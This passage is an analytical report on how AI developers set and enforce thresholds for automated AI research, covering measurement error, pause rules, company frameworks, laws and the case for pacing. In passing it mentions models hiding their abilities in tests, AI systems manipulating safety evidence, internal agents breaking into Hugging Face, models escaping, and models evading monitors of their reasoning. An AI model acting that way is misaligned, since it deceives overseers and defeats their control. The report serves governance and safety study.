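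It's better to group indicators by the sources of error they share. The index and the horizon could form one group, and staff polls and other self-reports another. Each group then supplies one estimate, however many indicators it contains. The most valuable addition is evidence with a different source of error. For example, records of how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed training result don't depend on staff opinions of the model or on how hard the model tries in a test of research skill.

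The rule for combining indicators also has to be fixed in advance. If a company has five independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm 23% of the time, so failing a model when *any* indicator shows a crossing would produce many false fails. Requiring *all* five to show one is worse for safety. If each detects a real crossing 80% of the time, all five will detect it together only 33% of the time. Correlation between the indicators makes both problems smaller, but nobody knows by how much. A sensible compromise is to base the verdict on one combined estimate and investigate further when any single indicator shows a crossing.

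### Softening the edge

With a single threshold, a small measurement error can reverse the verdict. *Graded tiers* reduce the effect of an error by dividing the response into smaller steps. With tiers at 1.5, 2 and 3 times the old pace, METR's estimate of 1.9 would imply a 56% probability that Anthropic is between 1.5 and 2, and a 37% probability that it is between 2 and 3. A mistake would probably be off by one tier, so the company would do somewhat too much or too little instead of everything or nothing. But each tier needs its own response, and the company has more boundaries to argue over.

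An *early-warning line* sits below the real limit to give the company time to prepare. A guard band also sits below the limit, but it allows for measurement error, and a company may need both. If the pace doubles every year and the company measures it every three months, the pace can rise by a factor of 1.19 between measurements. To be 95% sure of acting before the pace crosses the limit, the company would have to act at a measured pace of 1.54 ÷ 1.19, or about 1.3.

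METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for developers whose models are behind the best, shows how to put such a margin in writing. The developer publishes two sets of scores for each dangerous capability. One is its best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. The other is a lower set, and the developer is confident that a model scoring below it lacks the capability. Outsiders can then see the margin between the two and argue about its size before any model falls inside it.

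The template also includes a *duty to rule out* a crossing. A developer must act as if a model has a dangerous capability unless the developer can produce reasonably strong evidence, with a margin for safety, that the model lacks it. The evidence should come from tasks that any model with the capability could do. The model must keep failing these tasks even when testers try as hard to make it succeed as a malicious group that had stolen the model would. Testers might retrain the model for the task, connect it to useful tools or set several copies to work together.

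Requiring the company to rule out a crossing gives it a reason to improve its tests. If outsiders had to prove a crossing instead, the company would benefit from noisy tests and withheld data, because both make proof harder. In the worked example, halving the standard error would raise the trigger from 1.54 to 1.75. With the pace doubling every year, the company could work for about ten more weeks before it had to act. When most of the evidence for a threshold is inside the company, this is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

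The drawback is that a company can't rule out a crossing once its models can do all the available tasks. Anthropic had this problem with its old entry-level threshold in February. A company would then fail because it had no harder tests, whether or not its models were dangerous. Failing may still be the right default, but the public should be told that it means the company could not rule out a crossing.

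*Repeated tests* help because a false pass lasts only until the next test. METR's template requires a new round whenever a model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's worked example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month deadline comes first. If the same increase took half as long, the compute trigger would come first, after less than four months. The compute trigger therefore makes tests more frequent as progress speeds up, unlike a fixed schedule. Repetition averages out random errors, but a bad baseline or a model that hides its ability will distort every round in the same way.

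### If the alarm never stops

With wide margins, alarms will go off often, most of them will be false, and staff will learn to ignore them. With the larger standard error of 0.29, a company whose progress had not sped up would still measure above the 1.23 trigger in about one test out of four. If it tested every three months and the errors were independent, it would have a two-thirds chance of at least one false alarm a year.

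The best response to measurement error is to have a high first result trigger only a more careful test. Laboratories already do this when they screen farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. A pace rule could work the same way. A measurement above 1.23 would trigger a thorough study with an agreed method, and the threshold would count as crossed only if that study found more than 1.54. If the study had a standard error of 0.16 and its errors were independent of the screening test's, a company with no speed-up would fail both less than once in a thousand tries. The drawback is more false passes. A company exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing at each stage, or nearly 10% in total, so both cutoffs would have to be slightly lower to keep the original 5% tolerance.

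The careful study would also need a deadline, since the company keeps making progress while the study runs. If the rule requires evidence that the threshold has not been crossed, missing the deadline would count as crossing it.

How annoying the alarm becomes also depends on how the pace changes. If the pace doubles every year, it rises from 1.23 to 2 in about eight months, so the alarm is early but not pointless. If it settles at 1.5, the screening alarm will keep going off for years without the pace reaching 2, and the objection holds. The company should then pay for a more precise measurement, because lowering the burden of proof to silence the alarm would bring back the false passes that the margin was meant to prevent.

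## What should crossing the line stop?

If a model can help people make weapons, its developer can protect the public from most of the danger by not releasing it. Withholding release works much less well for a capability that speeds up other harms, because the model speeds up the company's research as soon as its own researchers start using it. They may start months before any customer does.

Suppose a company gives its researchers a new model in January and plans to release it in April. When April comes, the model fails a test for research automation, so the company cancels the release. If the model doubled the pace of research from January, the company has already made six months of normal progress in three months, and its research continues just as fast after the cancellation.

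Cancelling the release could even speed up the research for a while, since the chips that would have served customers could run more automated researchers. But the company would lose revenue that pays for later chips, so the long-run effect is unclear. The Institute for Progress warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and its public ones could concentrate power in that company.

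Withholding release keeps rival developers from using the model in their own research and prevents misuse by the public. But a rule that governs only release does not limit the main source of acceleration.

### Five things a company could change

Crossing the threshold could affect further training, internal use, public release, what the company discloses, or how it secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

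Halting large training runs delays the next model, but researchers can keep looking for better algorithms. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now improves at three times that pace, or 27-fold a year. During a six-month halt it would improve 5.2-fold, compared with 1.7-fold at the old pace. The first model trained after the halt would benefit from all of that improvement at once, so the halt could end in an unusually large jump in capabilities. The company would have to slow the research too, or use the halt to prepare for the jump.

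Limits on internal use act directly on the research. A company could ban AI agents from some tasks, require a person to approve each large experiment, or let agents work only under close monitoring. Monitoring slows research much less than a halt does. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. With a fixed number of chips, a company could then run about 83% as many AI researchers. Even if AI did all the research labour, and labour and compute counted equally, research output would fall by only about 9%.

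Better security stops a thief from gaining the same speed-up as the company, but it doesn't slow the company down. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the arrival of strong autonomous research ability is a natural deadline for having security, safety and governance measures ready. It also warns that a stolen or escaped model could keep improving itself or other systems.

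Disclosure doesn't slow anything directly, but it gives governments and defenders time to prepare. That makes it a good response to an early and uncertain warning, when a halt would be hard to justify.

### What each framework requires

OpenAI's framework generally requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. For self-improvement, however, the only specific requirement at High is security controls. A High rating for hacking also requires safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use, but a High rating for self-improvement does not, even though a research speed-up begins with internal use.

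OpenAI gave up very little by rating GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, because the model's ratings for biology and hacking already required security at least as strong.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI writes those standards, so it has a lot of control over how long the halt lasts. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

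Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At its threshold for automated research, its own plan includes:

- ambitious and possibly unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security problems, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles
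- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and goals
- risk reports that at least one independent outside expert reviews.

None of these requires Anthropic to stop training or using a model. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Developers would have to argue that no insider, not even the chief executive, could easily misuse the models. They would probably also need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Because AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety case, developers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning but does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

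Anthropic's reporting rules cover internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed.

Google comes closest to regulating internal use directly. Once a model reaches one of its research thresholds, Google requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before public release and before "high-risk internal deployment", but not before further development. Google recommends RAND's third security level for AI that has substantially accelerated research and the fourth for AI that can automate it. It recommends the lower level for acceleration partly because it expects the speed-up to come from integrating models into a company's way of working, and a thief who stole the weights would not get that integration.

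The weak point is that Google decides which internal uses count as "high-risk". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgement.

| Decision | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic's own plan | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Continues under security controls | Halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No automatic halt | Continues if security is adequate |
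| Internal use | No specific limit for self-improvement | Needs safeguards | Logging and analysis of critical work | Safety case if high-risk |
| Public release | Safeguards first | Safeguards first | Stronger testing of safeguards | Safety case first |
| Weight security | High standard | Critical standard, still to be written in 2025 | Research on new methods | RAND level 3 or 4 |
| Disclosure | Results for major releases | Results for major releases | Risk reports with outside review | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

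### What OpenAI stopped in August

No company has yet declared a model Critical for self-improvement, but OpenAI's response to a model that may have been Critical for hacking suggests what a halt might look like. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

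By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested smaller ones. Some Astra training continued under the new rules, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

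On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

This was a selective pause, which makes sense for hacking because better isolation and monitoring directly reduce the chance that a model breaks out. The same measures would do less about the pace of research. A perfectly isolated and obedient model could still help researchers build its successor in a fifth of the usual time, and the rest of the world would have no extra time to prepare.

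Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI depends heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports that the company is becoming less able to rely on this. Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at controlling what they write. A company that allows internal use only if it can monitor the models therefore needs to decide in advance what happens if the monitoring stops working.

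### Should the rules depend on competitors?

All three companies' requirements depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a poorly protected model, but only if it can rigorously confirm the facts. Google may accept weaker security if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. It recommends its highest security level for automated research only if the whole field adopts that level.

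Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past its threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained. It would then wait until its own protections were at least as good. Anthropic would also strongly consider a pause in other situations, but does not commit to one.

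The best argument for these clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The argument that stopping is pointless if other companies continue works better for some harms than for others. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a second model changes little. But if two companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of an internal model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. If one of them stops, the chance falls to 5%. Stopping therefore reduces the overall risk even if the other company continues, though this benefit could be lost if stopping made the other company more reckless.

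Google's rules partly reflect this difference. When Google judges whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, it considers what other public models can already do. It doesn't list that factor for automated research, although it still compares its security with other companies'.

The clauses also have different defaults when a company lacks information about its rivals, and companies rarely know much about one another's unreleased models. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it has proof about a rival, whereas Anthropic is committed to delay only if it has evidence about rivals, so it can continue when it knows too little. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its clauses applies.

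Anthropic has some safeguards against relying too freely on comparisons with competitors. If these comparisons play a major role in a decision to go ahead when the industry's risk is high, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the decision more visible, but every company may still be waiting for the others to move first.

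### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models. The Institute for Progress reviewed the laws in August 2026 and found that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. By its reading, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal agents had broken into Hugging Face. SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research is creating a catastrophic danger.

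Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of both SB 53 and that code. The framework covers publicly released models and, "in some cases", the risk that internal models get around oversight. Under that wording, it might not cover an internal model that sped up research dramatically but never evaded oversight.

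The document OpenAI wrote for regulators treats self-improvement as one possible source of a loss of control and has no separate category for research acceleration. It divides loss of control into three tiers according to how skilled, autonomous and deceptive a model is. None of the tiers refers to how fast AI is progressing. OpenAI's voluntary framework goes further on this point, because it refers to a fivefold pace of progress.

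One bill in Congress names the capability. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. President Trump has also set up a framework for evaluating frontier models before release, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes as voluntary.

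Reporting duties would help outsiders notice that a threshold had been crossed, but someone would still have to decide how to respond. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the companies to agree on a framework for it immediately, which suggests they do not think their own laws are enough.

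### The case for pacing research

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people have signed the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count that he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

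The letter argues that society may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that they don't yet have a way to slow down together. It does not call for a slowdown now. According to Fortune (2026), one of the signatories' main worries is that misaligned AI systems could take over much of the work of building their successors.

Extra time may also be more useful than it used to be. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes no longer thinks slowing down is pointless, because he has seen how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers. He used to think that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. If safety researchers work three times as fast, they can do as much in a six-month delay as they used to do in 18 months.

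Pachocki goes further than the letter. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI proposed in December that the first shared check should test how well people can monitor a model.

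OpenAI's actions have been less cautious than the essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the essay appeared three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki calls for coordination because he thinks competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone, so the release does not strictly contradict his essay. But it is a reason to give more weight to pauses that companies have carried out than to ones they say they would support.

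Others want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed slowing research enough to put off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

### The case against

A slowdown would delay the dangers of AI, but also benefits such as new medicines and faster economic growth. It could also hold back safety. Pachocki points out that important advances in alignment and monitoring came out of general AI progress. For example, OpenAI could only start reading models' reasoning once it had built models that reason in words. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other people's AI.

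The disadvantage of stopping alone is an even harder problem between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong objection to an American halt without an agreement, but a weaker one to the letter, which asks for tools that would let countries slow down together and check that the others were doing so.

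Critics can also argue that the evidence is too thin. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop, describes a split between observers who expect automation to cause rapid acceleration and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no recent speed-up. METR estimated in November that the pace at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which weakens this objection, but that estimate covers one company, and the figure for all developers was only 1.4 times the old pace.

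The Institute for Progress tested the letter's three main claims separately. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments. The institute concluded that the risk justifies preparing now, but did not argue that the current level of automation justifies slowing down.

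It recommends that the government work with companies in advance on guidelines for shifting resources out of the riskiest research once a threshold is crossed. Some of the chips could go to serving customers, the reverse of what may happen when a company withholds a release. It also calls for investment in ways to verify how other companies and countries are using their chips, since an agreement is of little use if nobody can detect cheating. It warns that without such preparation, a frightened public could push politicians into cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres.

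Pacing of this kind would slow a company without stopping it, and could still leave progress faster than it used to be. For example, a company might be moving at double its old overall pace, with software progress at three times its old rate. To bring the overall pace down to 1.5 times, it would have to cut software progress to twice the old rate. On the simplest assumptions, that means moving a third of its research staff, AI agents and experiment chips to safety or other work.

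A cut of that size would be hard for a company to make while its rivals continued at full speed. It would be easier if all the companies had agreed to it and could check one another's chips, but the technology for those checks still needs development. If a threshold is supposed to trigger a coordinated slowdown, that work has to begin before anyone crosses it. Companies don't have to wait for that work before adopting responses they can manage alone, such as tighter security, monitored internal use and prompt disclosure.
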